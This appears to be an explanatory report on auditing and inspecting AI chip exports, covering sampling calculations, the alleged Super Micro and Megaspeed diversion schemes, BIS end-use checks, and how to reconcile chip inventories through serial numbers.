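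Suppose the invoices and delivery notes for the Johor order list 125 servers, but the data centre's installation log lists 118. The operator says two are away for repair and one is a boxed spare. The auditor can check the repairs with the server maker and open the box. That still leaves four servers, or 32 chips, unexplained. Repairs can also change the chips inside a server, so a chip serial number that doesn't match is not a concern if the server maker recorded the replacement.

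Comparing lists from different customers can reveal copied serial numbers. If data centres in Johor and Jakarta report the same serial number, at least one of them is wrong. The server maker could spot the duplicate, but neither customer could do so from its own records.

At the site, the auditor should see the machines switched on and read the serial numbers from their electronics as well as their labels. Running a short calculation on all eight chips in a server is a good way to check that the case isn't empty. Servers still in boxes need more attention than those in racks, because no one is using them and the buyer should be able to explain why.

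### How many machines to check

A large site may have thousands of servers, and checking every one takes a long time. If a fraction *p* of the servers is missing, a randomly chosen server has a chance of 1 − *p* of being there. The chance that *n* randomly chosen servers are all there is about (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times, so:

Chance of finding at least one missing server ≈ 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

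With 5% missing and 59 checks:

1 − 0.95^59 ≈ 0.95

Smaller losses need many more checks:

| Share of servers missing | Random checks for a 95% chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|
| 20% | 14 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 2% | 149 |
| 1% | 299 |

The size of a site has little effect on how many servers an auditor needs to check, unless the checks cover a large share of them. Fifty-nine checks work about as well for 20,000 servers as for 2,000. If six of the 125 servers in Johor were missing, 49 checks would be enough.

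Even if an auditor finds all 59 sampled servers, many others could be missing. If 5% of the servers were missing from a site that should have 2,100, that would be 105 servers, or 840 chips if each server holds eight. If those chips were H100s, they would exceed the remote-access threshold. The auditor would still have about a one in 20 chance of finding all 59 sampled servers.

Repeating the audit makes small losses easier to detect. If 1% of servers are missing, one round of 59 checks has a 45% chance of detecting at least one missing server. Four rounds in a year, with a new random selection each time, have a 91% chance. Repeat visits can also detect servers removed since the last visit. Visits should be irregular, since an operator who knows the date can borrow machines for the day.

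The formula depends on three assumptions:

- **Random choice.** The auditor has to pick the servers, ideally by drawing serial numbers after arriving, from every building where the customer keeps machines. If the operator chooses which room to show, the result applies only to that room.
- **A true inventory list.** If the customer bought another 100 servers under a different company's name, they are not on the list and no amount of sampling will reveal whether they have gone.
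- **Genuine machines.** The auditor must be able to tell a working server from a box with the right label.

### The Super Micro case

US prosecutors allege that people connected with Super Micro got around all of these safeguards. The indictment, unsealed in March 2026, names Wally Liaw, who co-founded the company and was a board member and senior vice-president; Steven Chang, who ran its Taiwan office; and Willy Sun, an outside broker whom prosecutors call a "fixer".

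The Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* alleges that Liaw and Chang directed executives at a Southeast Asian company, which the indictment calls Company-1, to order servers as if for its own use, and that false documents supported this claim inside Super Micro. According to the release, Company-1 bought $2.5 billion worth of servers across 2024 and 2025, and a logistics company repacked servers in unmarked boxes for shipment to China. The prosecutors' figure of $510 million for diverted servers covers only late April to mid-May 2025.

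Super Micro's compliance staff became suspicious. *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), an account based on the indictment, describes how they put shipments on hold and started audits as Company-1's orders grew. Liaw and Chang allegedly worked to get the holds lifted. Chang is also accused of controlling access during audits, arranging for a "friendly" auditor and helping to produce false leases that made it look as if Company-1 had enough data-centre space for its purchases.

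In August 2025, the compliance team recorded 2,107 servers, according to EconoTimes. Prosecutors allege that inspectors were looking at non-working copies in a rented warehouse and that the real servers had already gone to China. KEYT reports that Sun allegedly sent one auditor photos and videos of the staged servers while the auditor was "off-site enjoying entertainment paid for" by Company-1.

If the 2,107 servers had been real eight-chip H100 machines, they would have held 16,856 chips and needed about 21 megawatts, twice the level at which BIS recommends extra scrutiny. The servers were in a warehouse, so an auditor would naturally ask where Company-1 planned to run them. If prosecutors are right, the leases offered as an answer were false, and a call to the landlord might have revealed this.

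Some of the same dummies were allegedly reused for a Commerce Department inspection that December. The day before the visit, surveillance cameras recorded Sun and another broker at the warehouse. Prosecutors say the two men used a hair dryer to remove labels and serial-number stickers and attach them to the dummies and their boxes. EconoTimes reports that Sun allegedly answered questions while posing as an assistant at the buyer's law firm.

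| Alleged deception | Assumption it broke | What might have exposed it |
|---|---|---|
| Dummy servers in the warehouse | Genuine machines | Switching on a few servers |
| Serial-number stickers on dummies | Genuine machines: a sticker no longer identified the server on the list | Reading the number from the electronics |
| Photos and videos sent to an absent auditor | Random choice, because Sun could decide what to show | An auditor on site, drawing serial numbers |
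| A "friendly" auditor and controlled access | Random choice | An auditor whom neither sales staff nor the customer chose |
| Orders in another company's name | True inventory list | Comparing orders, payments and owners across customers |

If every server in the warehouse was a dummy, an auditor could have discovered this by switching on any one of them, but not by counting labels, even all 2,107.

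The last row of the table comes from a new indictment, unsealed on 8 December 2026 and announced in the Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026). It adds Shuwei Sam Shao, a Chinese national. Shao allegedly used his own companies to hide that orders were for Megaspeed and customers in China, according to The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026).

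According to Second Order by TKN's summary, a broker was asked in about January 2025 to order more than 1,000 servers through a Japanese company because Megaspeed could not pass the server maker's compliance checks. The server maker put a hold on Megaspeed in late February. Weeks later, a Southeast Asian company was allegedly told to order 1,000 servers for a customer that prosecutors describe as tied to the Chinese military. If this account is right, the compliance team had identified a risky buyer, but the orders avoided its hold because they were placed under other companies' names. Shao allegedly financed the purchases, so checking who paid might have shown that the orders were connected.

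The defendants have responded differently:

| Person | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Willy Sun | Pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts; sentencing due on 8 September 2027 |
| Wally Liaw | Denies the charges and awaits trial; due in court on 3 May 2027 |
| Steven Chang | At large; no plea |
| Shuwei Sam Shao | At large; no plea |

Sun admitted conspiring to violate export controls, smuggle goods, defraud the United States and obstruct justice, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). His plea agreement, which EconoTimes dates to 12 November, requires him to provide information and testify if prosecutors ask. The plea is strong evidence of his own part, but it does not prove the case against Liaw. Bloomberg's *Super Micro Co-Founder Pleads Not Guilty in China Smuggling Case* (2026) reported that Liaw pleaded not guilty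 on 1 April. Sun is due to be sentenced four months after Liaw's court date, so Liaw's lawyers could argue that Sun has a reason to please the prosecution. Megaspeed, Super Micro and Nvidia are not defendants.

Super Micro's chief executive, Charles Liang, said the individuals had deceived the company and broken its policies. Its independent directors opened an investigation. The company later dismissed several employees and said senior management had not known about the illicit sales, according to Tom's Hardware's *Supermicro fires several employees following investigation*. If prosecutors are right about Liaw, who was a senior vice-president, that statement can be true only of the rest of senior management.

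### Who should run the audit

The seller, an outside firm or the government can be behind an audit, and each has different strengths.

| | Seller-run | Independent | Government-ordered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Full sales and factory records; customer sites if the contract allows | Whatever the client and the customer agree to show | Seller's records by subpoena or licence condition; foreign sites usually need consent |
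| Incentive | Avoiding penalties, but also keeping a customer | Reputation, but the client pays and may hire the firm again | Satisfying the government, though the company may still choose and pay the auditor |
| Legal force | Can stop deliveries or end the contract | None, unless the client or a regulator acts | Refusal can cost a licence or bring penalties |

Sellers usually have the best information. Only the server maker can easily identify which eight chips it put in a particular machine, and its engineers should recognise a dummy server. But a seller may lose a profitable account if an audit finds a problem. At Super Micro, prosecutors allege that two managers with an interest in the sales undermined the staff responsible for checking them. The Keelung indictment, which includes an Nvidia manager, raises the same concern that the people who know a company's checks best may help to get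 around them.

Personal ties can also create a conflict of interest. Huang did not disclose his relationship with Alice Huang while Nvidia did business with Megaspeed. He says he never gave her confidential information. Even so, a compliance officer who wanted to stop sales to Megaspeed would have been acting against a company whose executive was close to the boss.

Nvidia is now creating a chief compliance officer position that will report to both its chief executive, Jensen Huang, and the board. Reporting to the board matters more, because Huang is also responsible for sales. The officer would be more independent if the board alone could overrule a hold on a shipment and had to record its reasons.

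An outside firm has fewer ties to the sales department, but its independence depends on who hires it. Super Micro's independent directors hired the law firm Munger, Tolles & Olson, which hired the consultancy AlixPartners for its accounting and audit expertise. Fortune (2026) reported that the two firms would report directly to two of those directors. This is better than reporting to managers whose conduct may be under review. Rybicki, an outside commentator, told Fortune (2026) that a searching investigation without interference was "essential", given Liaw's seniority. But the investigation came after an indictment, and a customer in Southeast Asia would have no duty to let the firms into its warehouse.

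Independent audits of customers need similar protection. The auditor should not accept travel or entertainment from the customer, and the seller's sales staff should not choose the auditor. Changing auditors every year or two would make it harder for a customer to cultivate a friendly one. Sending the report to BIS and the seller at the same time would help prevent the seller from hiding a bad result.

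BIS could require such an audit as a condition of a licence. For the Johor order, it could approve the licence on the condition that an auditor it accepts checks 49 randomly chosen servers within 60 days of installation and again each year. BIS would not need to send any of its few inspectors, and the seller would face a penalty if the audit did not happen. But the condition would cover only licensed sales, and most of the chips already in Malaysia arrived without a licence.

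For those older chips, access depends largely on the sales contract. If it gives the seller no right to inspect, the customer can refuse. The seller can then withhold new servers, repairs and software support. That matters to a cloud company that plans to expand, but it would matter little to a shell company that has already sent its servers to China and has no plans to grow.

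## Inspecting buyers on site: government end-use checks

A government inspector has more leverage than a seller's auditor because a company that refuses an inspection may lose access to American goods altogether. But BIS agents have no police powers abroad, so they cannot force their way into a data centre in Johor or seize a server there. They need the Malaysian government's permission and, usually, the company's cooperation.

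In what BIS calls an end-use check, an inspector visits the buyer's premises, looks for the goods and asks what they are for. BIS has used these checks for decades on machine tools, aircraft parts and laboratory equipment, and it follows much the same procedure for AI servers.

### From choosing a buyer to recording a result

BIS analysts use licence applications, export declarations, tips and intelligence to choose which buyers to visit. An unknown buyer, an unusually large order or an address shared with a restricted company would each be a reason for a visit. Other departments that review a licence application can also ask for a check.

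BIS targets its checks at buyers it considers risky, so the results are a poor guide to buyers in general. If a tenth of checks find problems, the share of all exports that buyers divert could be much lower. It could also be higher, because BIS doesn't visit smugglers it doesn't know about.

BIS can visit before or after the goods ship:

| | Pre-licence check | Post-shipment verification |
|---|---|---|
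| Timing | Before BIS decides on an application | After delivery |
| Main question | Is this a real company that could use the goods as it claims? | Are the goods where the papers put them, and in the declared use? |
| For the 125 servers ordered for Johor | Does the buyer have a lease, enough power and genuine customers? | Are all 125 servers there, with the right serial numbers? |
| After a bad result | BIS can refuse the licence | BIS can investigate and restrict later sales, but the chips may have gone |

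BIS can make a pre-licence check only when someone applies for a licence. Until November 2026, most buyers in Malaysia and Singapore could get AI chips without a licence, so BIS could usually inspect only after delivery, and only if it knew about the sale. The new licence requirement for five countries lets BIS visit before delivery. BIS will probably learn most from these visits when the buyer is a young company with an empty building, since a check after delivery might come too late.

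Next, an American official, often at the embassy, asks the host government to agree. Some governments let the Americans visit if the company is willing, while others send their own officials along. In China, requests go to the Ministry of Commerce, whose officials arrange and attend the visits under an understanding from 2004. Governments can have good reasons to hesitate, because the inspectors are foreign agents enforcing a foreign law that the host may not enforce itself. Singapore, for example, does not. Any delay gives a dishonest buyer more time to prepare.

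At the site, the inspector checks serial numbers much as a seller's auditor would. Most of BIS's inspectors are criminal investigators or trade specialists, so at a data centre they may need an engineer who can switch on a server and recognise what is inside. An engineer could help spot dummy servers like those that prosecutors in the Super Micro case say people staged for a Commerce Department inspection.

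The result may be favourable, unfavourable or inconclusive. Missing servers or an empty office would be unfavourable. A check is inconclusive if, for example, the host government has not agreed to it or nobody at the company can produce the papers. BIS then has several ways to respond:

| Response | What it does | Who learns of it |
|---|---|---|
| "Is informed" letter | Tells an exporter that it needs a licence to supply a particular customer | The companies that receive the letter |
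| Unverified List | Suspends licence exceptions for the buyer and requires extra paperwork on other sales | Everyone |
| Entity List | Requires licences for some or all US-controlled goods, which BIS often intends to refuse | Everyone |
| Criminal referral | Passes evidence of deliberate violations to prosecutors | Often nobody outside the investigation until charges follow |

The Unverified List names companies that BIS cannot confirm are genuine users of American goods. Being on it is not a finding of wrongdoing. Exporters must file a declaration for every shipment from the United States to a listed company, whatever its value. If the goods need no licence, they must also get a signed statement from the buyer about how it will use them. A company can come off the list once BIS has verified it. The list has less effect on sales of the most powerful AI chips, because many of those sales need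 a licence anyway, but a listing is still a reason for sellers to check the buyer more carefully.

In October 2022 BIS set deadlines for governments that block checks. If a government has not allowed a check within 60 days of the request, BIS starts the process of adding the company to the Unverified List. After another 60 days, it starts the process for the Entity List. Without these deadlines, a government could protect a smuggler by never answering. But they can also punish a company for its government's decision, which seems harsh if the company was willing to be checked. Companies can move between the lists. That December, the Department of Commerce's *Additions and Revisions to the Entity List* (2022) added new entries to the Entity List and made a matching removal from the Unverified List.

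A committee of several departments controls the Entity List. It adds a company by majority vote but must vote unanimously to remove or change an entry, according to a rule in the Federal Register (2024). One sceptical department can therefore keep a company on the list for years.

### How many checks BIS can make

In December 2024 the Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations reported on how American chips were reaching Russian weapons. It found that BIS was underfunded, had outdated technology and relied heavily on companies to police themselves. At the time, BIS had about a dozen export control officers posted abroad and an annual budget of $191 million, which paid for licensing as well as enforcement.

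Congress has since raised BIS's budget by 23%, to $235 million for fiscal year 2026, though the administration had asked for about $300 million. More money doesn't immediately produce more inspections, because BIS has to recruit officers, train them and get them accredited to an embassy. Meanwhile, its November 2026 rule added licensing work for five more countries.

In the early 2020s, BIS made roughly 1,000 to 1,500 end-use checks a year across all controlled products and handled nearly 40,000 licence applications a year. That is fewer than four checks for every 100 applications, and some checks concerned sales that needed no licence. The totals do not separate AI chips from other goods, so they do not show what share of AI chip buyers BIS has visited.

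More recent official statements have focused on prosecutions. In a joint statement on Megaspeed, the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) reported 17 defendants in six chip-smuggling investigations under the Trump administration and an eighteen-fold rise in export penalties compared with the Biden administration. They did not say how many inspections took place. Prosecutions are a poor substitute for that number, because a rise in prosecutions could mean better enforcement, more smuggling or both.

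If a dozen officers shared 1,500 checks equally, each would make 125 a year, about one every two working days. Agents visiting from the United States and commercial staff at embassies do some of these checks, but officers still have little time to go through a large data centre. In 2025 a single officer covered both Southeast Asia and Australasia.

Suppose that officer makes 125 visits a year and a quarter of them, about 31, concern AI chips. If the region has 200 sites with controlled chips, visiting each site once would take more than six years, and many of the chips would be close to retirement by then.

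BIS can inspect more chips per visit by going to large sites first. A visit to one data centre with 16,000 chips covers as many chips as visits to 100 sites with 160 each. For a regulator worried about concentration, the share of chips inspected is therefore more useful than the number of checks. This approach may miss smugglers who split an order among small companies, as prosecutors allege happened in several of the cases.

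### The visit to Megaspeed

Megaspeed began in 2015 as 7Road International and later changed its name, according to AsiaOne's *What we know about Megaspeed, Singapore-based customer of Nvidia* (2026). The American and Singaporean governments have both published accounts of their investigations, which give most of these dates:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2024 | The Commerce Department notices suspicious activity while monitoring for chip diversion and opens an investigation |
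| February 2025 | Singapore's police and customs service open their own investigation into Megaspeed and other companies |
| May 2025 | Commerce investigators ask Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed |
| June 2025 | Nvidia puts Megaspeed on its "no sell" list |
| 24 June 2025 | BIS agents carry out a check at Megaspeed and interview its chief executive, Alice Huang |
| After the check | The Justice Department takes the lead in a criminal investigation |
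| February 2026 | Singapore's police find insufficient evidence of offences by Alice Huang over possible inaccurate declarations |
| 16 November 2026 | The US departments publish their timeline |
| 23 November 2026 | BIS adds Megaspeed to the Entity List |

Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs says Singapore learned of the American interest in Megaspeed only on the day of the check. By then, the two governments' investigations of the company had overlapped for about four months. Singapore had declarations made there about the servers, and BIS was asking Nvidia for sales records, so sharing information earlier might have helped both.

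The US departments call the visit an "enforcement action" carried out with Singaporean law enforcement officials, while the ministry calls it a "voluntary" post-shipment verification at which Alice Huang was present. Both descriptions can be accurate, since BIS may have visited as part of an investigation but relied on the company's agreement to get in. Singapore's police, who had firmer powers, interviewed Huang the same day and impounded her passport.

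It is unclear what the inspectors could have seen. According to the ministry, companies under investigation had bought the servers and exported them through Singapore to Malaysia, without the servers entering the Singapore market. At an office in Singapore, BIS could have read contracts and shipping papers and questioned the chief executive. It would have needed another visit, with Malaysian consent, to count servers in Malaysia. Neither government has published an inventory or the result of the check.

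Police concluded that Alice Huang knowingly gave them inaccurate information to play down her role in Megaspeed. They gave her a stern warning and barred her from returning to Singapore. Their conclusion casts doubt on what she told investigators about the company, but it is not evidence that any chips went to China. Police are still investigating Megaspeed and six other people, none of whom has been in Singapore since February 2025. At a meeting in Washington in mid-November 2026, the two governments agreed to keep discussing the case, but Garekar reports that they disclosed no next steps.

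Megaspeed says that its business is "legitimate and lawful" and that Alice Huang left on 30 August 2025 (The Straits Times, *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024*, 2026). It also says it cooperated with the Commerce Department (Cheong, *Megaspeed has hired a US law firm to review export control compliance*, 2026). Megaspeed had not been charged with any crime when BIS listed it.

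### Restrictions on contact with Nvidia

News reports have raised doubts about how freely BIS could investigate. YAC News' *U.S. officials restricted Nvidia chip-smuggling inquiry after lawyer's call* (2026), which draws on other outlets' reporting, reports that Commerce investigators were told in 2025 to clear all contact with Nvidia through Jeffrey Kessler, the political appointee who runs BIS. Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, had called Kessler weeks earlier. In August 2025, Teter emailed the investigators that Kessler had allowed Nvidia to contact them.

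Investigators were also reportedly ordered not to name Megaspeed in external communications. The Justice Department later asked BIS to pause its investigation and then took over.

BIS responded that it conducts all enforcement "strictly by the book". A Commerce official said Kessler had told the agents to do the same and had not directed them to share information with Nvidia. Nvidia said Teter had called to provide information, understand the rules and help stop illegal shipments.

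The departments wrote in their joint statement that they wanted to correct "inaccurate information circulating in public reporting", but they did not say which reports were wrong. They did not mention the instruction about Nvidia or the reported pause, and their timeline is compatible with both. Prosecutors often ask another agency to stop its interviews when they take over a case, and a senior official may want to know when staff talk to a company as important as Nvidia. The timing of Teter's call is suggestive, but it does not show that the call led to the instruction or that the instruction slowed the case.

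The reported ban on naming Megaspeed might have done more damage than the instruction about Nvidia. To find servers, an investigator has to ask server makers, landlords, power companies and foreign customs officers about a particular customer, which is hard to do without naming that customer. If the ban covered those enquiries, it would have made counting the chips much harder. The order itself, including its date and any exceptions, would show whether it covered them.

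Nvidia has said that it never received a formal warning. Gioino quotes a spokesperson as saying that Megaspeed was neither on the Entity List nor the subject of an "is informed" letter when Nvidia blocked it. That is a fair point about Nvidia's legal duties, but BIS had asked for Nvidia's Megaspeed sales records a month earlier, and a compliance department would normally treat such a request as a warning.

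BIS may have had a reason to hold back a letter, because a sudden end to sales can alert the customer and give it time to destroy records. That reason became much weaker once agents questioned the chief executive in person. Senator Tim Scott has asked the Commerce Department for a list of every "is informed" letter since January 2025.

### How much Megaspeed bought

Megaspeed reportedly acquired more than 136,000 Nvidia chips, within total purchases of $4.6 billion to $4.8 billion since 2023, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Placed Megaspeed on No-Sales List After Records Request* (2026). Dividing one figure by the other gives a rough check:

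$4.6 billion ÷ 136,000 ≈ $33,800 per chip, or $271,000 per eight-chip server

$4.8 billion ÷ 136,000 ≈ $35,300 per chip, or $282,000 per eight-chip server

These are plausible prices for H100 servers and close to the $281,000 in the Earthmade case. The figures are therefore consistent, but they may come from the same trade records, in which case their agreement is little evidence that they are accurate. If all the chips were H100s, their combined computing power would be about 179 times the threshold for BIS's new remote-access control.

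YAC News gives a figure of at least $4.8 billion for a narrower period, June 2024 to February 2026. That period ends eight months after Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, but the end date may only reflect where the searched records stop. If some purchases took place after June 2025, investigators would want to know whether they came from distributors' stock, older orders or sellers that ignored the block.

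A much larger sum, $13.3 billion, comes from internal Megaspeed documents that Reuters examined. AsiaOne's *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (2026), whose headline figure is in Singapore dollars, describes the sum as the value of contracts for Nvidia hardware subject to US controls on China. The News International's *Megaspeed’s $13 billion Nvidia deals expose links to Alibaba and Inspur* (2026) counts 110 contracts, all approved in 2024 and 2025. But the total also includes deposits, loans and linked transactions, according to The Straits Times' *Megaspeed’s US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026), so it should not be used to estimate the number of chips.

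| Item in the documents | Amount | Problem with counting it as delivered hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Refundable deposits from Apex, a Singaporean unit of Alibaba | $3.6 billion | Megaspeed might return the money, or spend it on hardware that appears in another contract |
| Order for GB300 systems from a supplier linked to Inspur, a Chinese server maker | $804 million | The supplier may not have delivered the whole order |
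| Cloud-services agreements between Megaspeed's own subsidiaries | About $300 million | They may pay for the use of chips that the group already has |

The amounts for the first two items come from Stanciuc (2026), *Megaspeed records hit $13.3bn as Nvidia says its 'policy is to comply'*. The $8.5 billion gap between $13.3 billion and $4.8 billion is not a measure of missing servers. An investigator would have to trace each contract to an invoice, a payment and a delivery before adding anything to the count.

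The GB300 order would be a good place to start. Assuming a 72-chip rack costs $4 million, $804 million would buy about 200 racks, or roughly 14,500 chips. Customers began receiving the first GB300 racks in July 2025, so the BIS visit in June could not have covered them, however thorough it was.

Apex's role depends on whether it was buying machines or renting them. The Straits Times reports that its agreements covered systems built on Nvidia's Blackwell chips as well as computing capacity through 2028. Because Apex belongs to a Chinese company, a seller would have needed a licence to supply it with the controlled chips. Renting time on chips in Malaysia was different, because BIS's new user test did not exist in 2024 and 2025. If Apex only rented capacity, every chip could have stayed in Malaysia while a Chinese company used it. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce*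 (2026) reports that Alibaba denies Apex ever diverted restricted chips and says it will use all legal avenues to protect its rights and reputation.

### The listing and the promised count

Megaspeed was still not on the Entity List on 10 November 2026, according to *U.S. Commerce Has Not Added Megaspeed to Trade Blacklist* (EconoTimes, 2026). BIS added it on 23 November, according to *Trump admin adds Megaspeed to Commerce Department trade blacklist after Nvidia scandal* (Revell, 2026). That was 17 months after the visit. Nvidia's block may have stopped its own sales in the meantime, but it did not legally bind a server maker or reseller that already had chips. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has blamed Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick for not acting sooner.

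BIS listed seven companies in Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, among them Apex and several with Megaspeed in their names. Sellers now need a licence to supply them with anything subject to US export controls, and BIS will presume that it should refuse. Bot Mutiny quotes BIS's reason, the "significant risk" of the companies "being or becoming involved" in diversion. BIS can list a company without proving that diversion has happened, and it did not claim to have proved it here.

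The listing protects against new sales but doesn't help find chips already sold. It may make the search harder, because suppliers that can no longer sell Megaspeed servers or spare parts have less reason to visit its sites. But Megaspeed now has a strong incentive to account for its chips if it wants the committee to remove it from the list.

Megaspeed had already promised such an account. On 12 November it said it had hired an American law firm to lead a "comprehensive census" of its chips and independently verify its compliance, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). The census could be the most useful evidence in the case, but the law firm works for Megaspeed, which could keep an embarrassing result confidential or publish only a total.

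The count would be more convincing if it started from the sellers' records instead of Megaspeed's own. Counting would also be a large job, because 136,000 chips would fill 17,000 eight-chip servers. At one minute per server, a single inspector would need about 283 hours, or seven working weeks, excluding travel between sites.

The best-supported facts are that both governments investigated Megaspeed and that the servers Singapore examined went to Malaysia. The purchase totals are reported figures. American investigators suspect that chips went on to China, Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and no court has ruled on the allegation. Jensen Huang's admission that some Nvidia chips reached China does not connect them to Megaspeed. No public list shows which chips remain in Malaysia, which moved to another lawful site and which, if any, reached China.

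### What an inspector can prove in one visit

Suppose a BIS officer visits the Johor data centre on 10 March, switches on all 250 servers and matches the serial numbers of all 2,000 H100s. The officer has good evidence that the chips were there that day, but the operator could still move them the next day.

A second visit in September would reduce the doubt. If the officer found the same 250 servers, the servers had probably stayed in Johor all summer, because moving them out and back would be expensive and risky. Electricity records would make this more certain, because the servers use about 2.5 megawatts when busy. A long, unexplained fall in consumption would suggest that someone had switched them off or removed them.

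An inspector who finds the servers still has to establish who owns them. Many data centres rent space to several customers, and an operator could show an inspector machines that belong to someone else. The inspector would need the invoices, payment records and any lease or loan agreement. A lender might have the right to take the servers if the operator misses a payment, and could then move them to another country.

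Inspectors in the building will find it even harder to identify the user, because a server looks the same whether a Malaysian bank or the Shanghai software firm is logged in. The cloud company's contracts and access logs might show which one it is, but they may be stored in Singapore, where any consent Malaysia gave doesn't apply.

An officer who finds servers missing learns that their declared location is wrong. The servers might be at a repair shop or in Shenzhen, and BIS can withhold further licences until the operator accounts for them.

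## Reconciling the records into a count of chips

Audits and inspections account for chips one site at a time. To estimate how many are missing altogether, a regulator has to set the chips it has located against all the chips that exist:

Opening stock + production − retirements = chips located + chips not located

The opening stock is the number of chips in existence on the day the count starts, and retirements are chips that have since broken or been scrapped. The last term is the remainder, which includes smuggled chips but also chips in warehouses nobody has visited and chips whose owners have never had to report them. The count for a single country also adds imports and subtracts exports on the left.

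| Term | Best source for a regulator | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Opening stock | The previous count | There may not be one |
| Production | Records of TSMC, the packagers and the chip designer | Some chips fail tests late in production |
| Retirements | Repair, return and recycling records | Owners rarely have to report scrapping, and a "scrapped" chip may still work |
| Chips located | Audits, end-use checks, cloud companies' asset lists, monthly reports under the November 2026 rule | Each covers only some sites, on different dates |

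Licence applications and export declarations do not give any of these terms for the whole world. They record which shipments were permitted and which took place, so they mainly help a regulator decide where to look.

A regulator with no previous count can keep a separate account for each chip model, starting from zero on the day the first one left the factory. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China jointly halt the most dangerous AI development, and would track new chips separately from existing ones. New chips are easier to track because they come from a few factories. To find existing chips, the proposal relies on intelligence agencies, power-consumption data, inspections and whistleblowers, among other sources.

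Researchers outside government have less data to work with. Epoch AI's *AI chips* describes the group's sales database, which uses financial reports and company disclosures to give a rough production figure. Epoch also uses customs records to estimate where the chips went. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that, since 2022, about 72% of AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips China makes itself.

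### Counting each chip once, in one unit

Suppose a Taiwanese server maker sells an eight-chip server to a distributor in Singapore, which sells it to a reseller in Kuala Lumpur, which sells it to the operator in Johor. The three invoices cover the same eight chips, but adding them up gives 24. The safest rule is to count chips only at the factory, to measure production, and at the data centre, to establish location. The invoices in between help to trace a missing server but should never go into the total.

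Repairs can cause the same mistake. If Nvidia replaces a faulty chip, then repairs the old one and resells it, the repaired chip is already in the production figure.

Totals by owner can also contain errors. Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) records that the group had not properly subtracted Oracle's Nvidia chips from its "Other" category, which inflated the overall total by around 1 million H100-equivalents, or about 5%. (An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100.) Epoch corrected the error, but it was larger than the group's central estimate of all the computing power smuggled into China by the end of 2025, which Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) puts at 660,000 H100-equivalents.

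To convert a chip into H100-equivalents, one can divide its TPP by the H100's 15,832. A B200 comes to about 2.27 and an older A100 to about 0.315. A site with 1,000 H100s, 500 B200s and 800 A100s therefore has:

1,000 + (500 × 2.27) + (800 × 0.315) ≈ 2,390 H100-equivalents

Epoch compares chips at their 8-bit speed, which gives the same ratio between the H100 and B200 as TPP does. But a GB300 counts as about 2.5 H100s at 8-bit speed and about 3.8 by TPP, so anyone comparing two totals that include the newest chips should check which method produced each one.

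The regulator should reconcile each chip model separately before converting the counts to H100-equivalents. If 1,000 B200s are missing and a clerk has counted 2,270 H100s twice, the two discrepancies cancel out after conversion and the account appears to balance.

### When a shortfall may be only a counting error

Take an invented account with no opening stock and no retirements. The regulator estimates that factories made 1,000,000 chips and that 950,000 are in known places. Each figure has an uncertainty of 5%, meaning one standard deviation, a common measure of the typical size of an error. If the two errors are independent, the uncertainty of the difference is:

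√(50,000² + 47,500²) ≈ 69,000

So the remainder is 50,000 chips, with a standard deviation of 69,000. The 95% range, about two standard deviations either way, runs from −85,000 to 185,000. Negative values are impossible, since nobody can locate more chips than exist, but zero and 150,000 are both well inside the range. The regulator therefore cannot tell whether any chips are missing, or rule out that smugglers have taken enough for a very large training cluster.

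A gap of 50,000 would be two standard deviations from zero only if both figures were accurate to about 1.8%. Estimates based on revenue and average prices are unlikely to be that accurate.

The formula also holds only if the errors are independent. If the analyst converted dollars to chip counts using the same wrong price on both sides, the errors would largely cancel and the gap would be more reliable than the formula indicates.

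Subtraction can't measure smuggling at the global scale. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* cites an Epoch estimate that the leading designers' chips total 20 million H100-equivalents. A 5% error in that figure would be 1 million H100-equivalents, enough to hide Epoch's entire central estimate of smuggled chips.

Comparing counts can reveal missing chips at a single customer, where the missing share may be much larger than the counting errors. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) reports that Nvidia's audit of Megaspeed in late 2025 found about 86,000 of the company's roughly 136,000 chips. If each figure had an uncertainty of 5%, the gap of 50,000 would have an uncertainty of only about 8,000. Counting errors of that size could not explain the gap, so either the chips were gone or the auditors had not yet visited every place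 where Megaspeed kept them.

Nvidia says it was the second. It visited more warehouses and later said it had identified "substantially" all of the chips, and Jensen Huang said it had "counted every one". But Nvidia has not said how many chips it found in the extra warehouses. It also told officials it had visited eight data-centre operators, two of which said they did not have Megaspeed's servers. A list of serial numbers, with the place and date of each reading, would let BIS check Nvidia's answer.

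### Matching serial numbers

With serial numbers, the regulator no longer has to subtract one estimate from another. It takes the factory's list of 1,000,000 numbers and crosses off each one that an auditor or inspector has read from a working machine. If 50,000 are left, it can look into them one by one. In the invented account, the follow-up might go like this:

| Result | Chips |
|---|---|
| No match at first | 50,000 |
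| In transit or in a distributor's stock | −18,000 |
| Scrapped or replaced during repair | −7,000 |
| Misread or mistyped | −5,000 |
| Still missing | 20,000 |

Some of the 950,000 matches will be false, for example because someone has programmed a copied number into another machine. If up to 0.5% are false, up to 4,750 more chips are missing, which puts the total missing between 20,000 and 25,000. That range is far more useful than an estimate of 50,000 give or take 69,000. The regulator also knows the last recorded buyer of each missing chip, so if one reseller bought 6,000 of them, investigators can start with that reseller.

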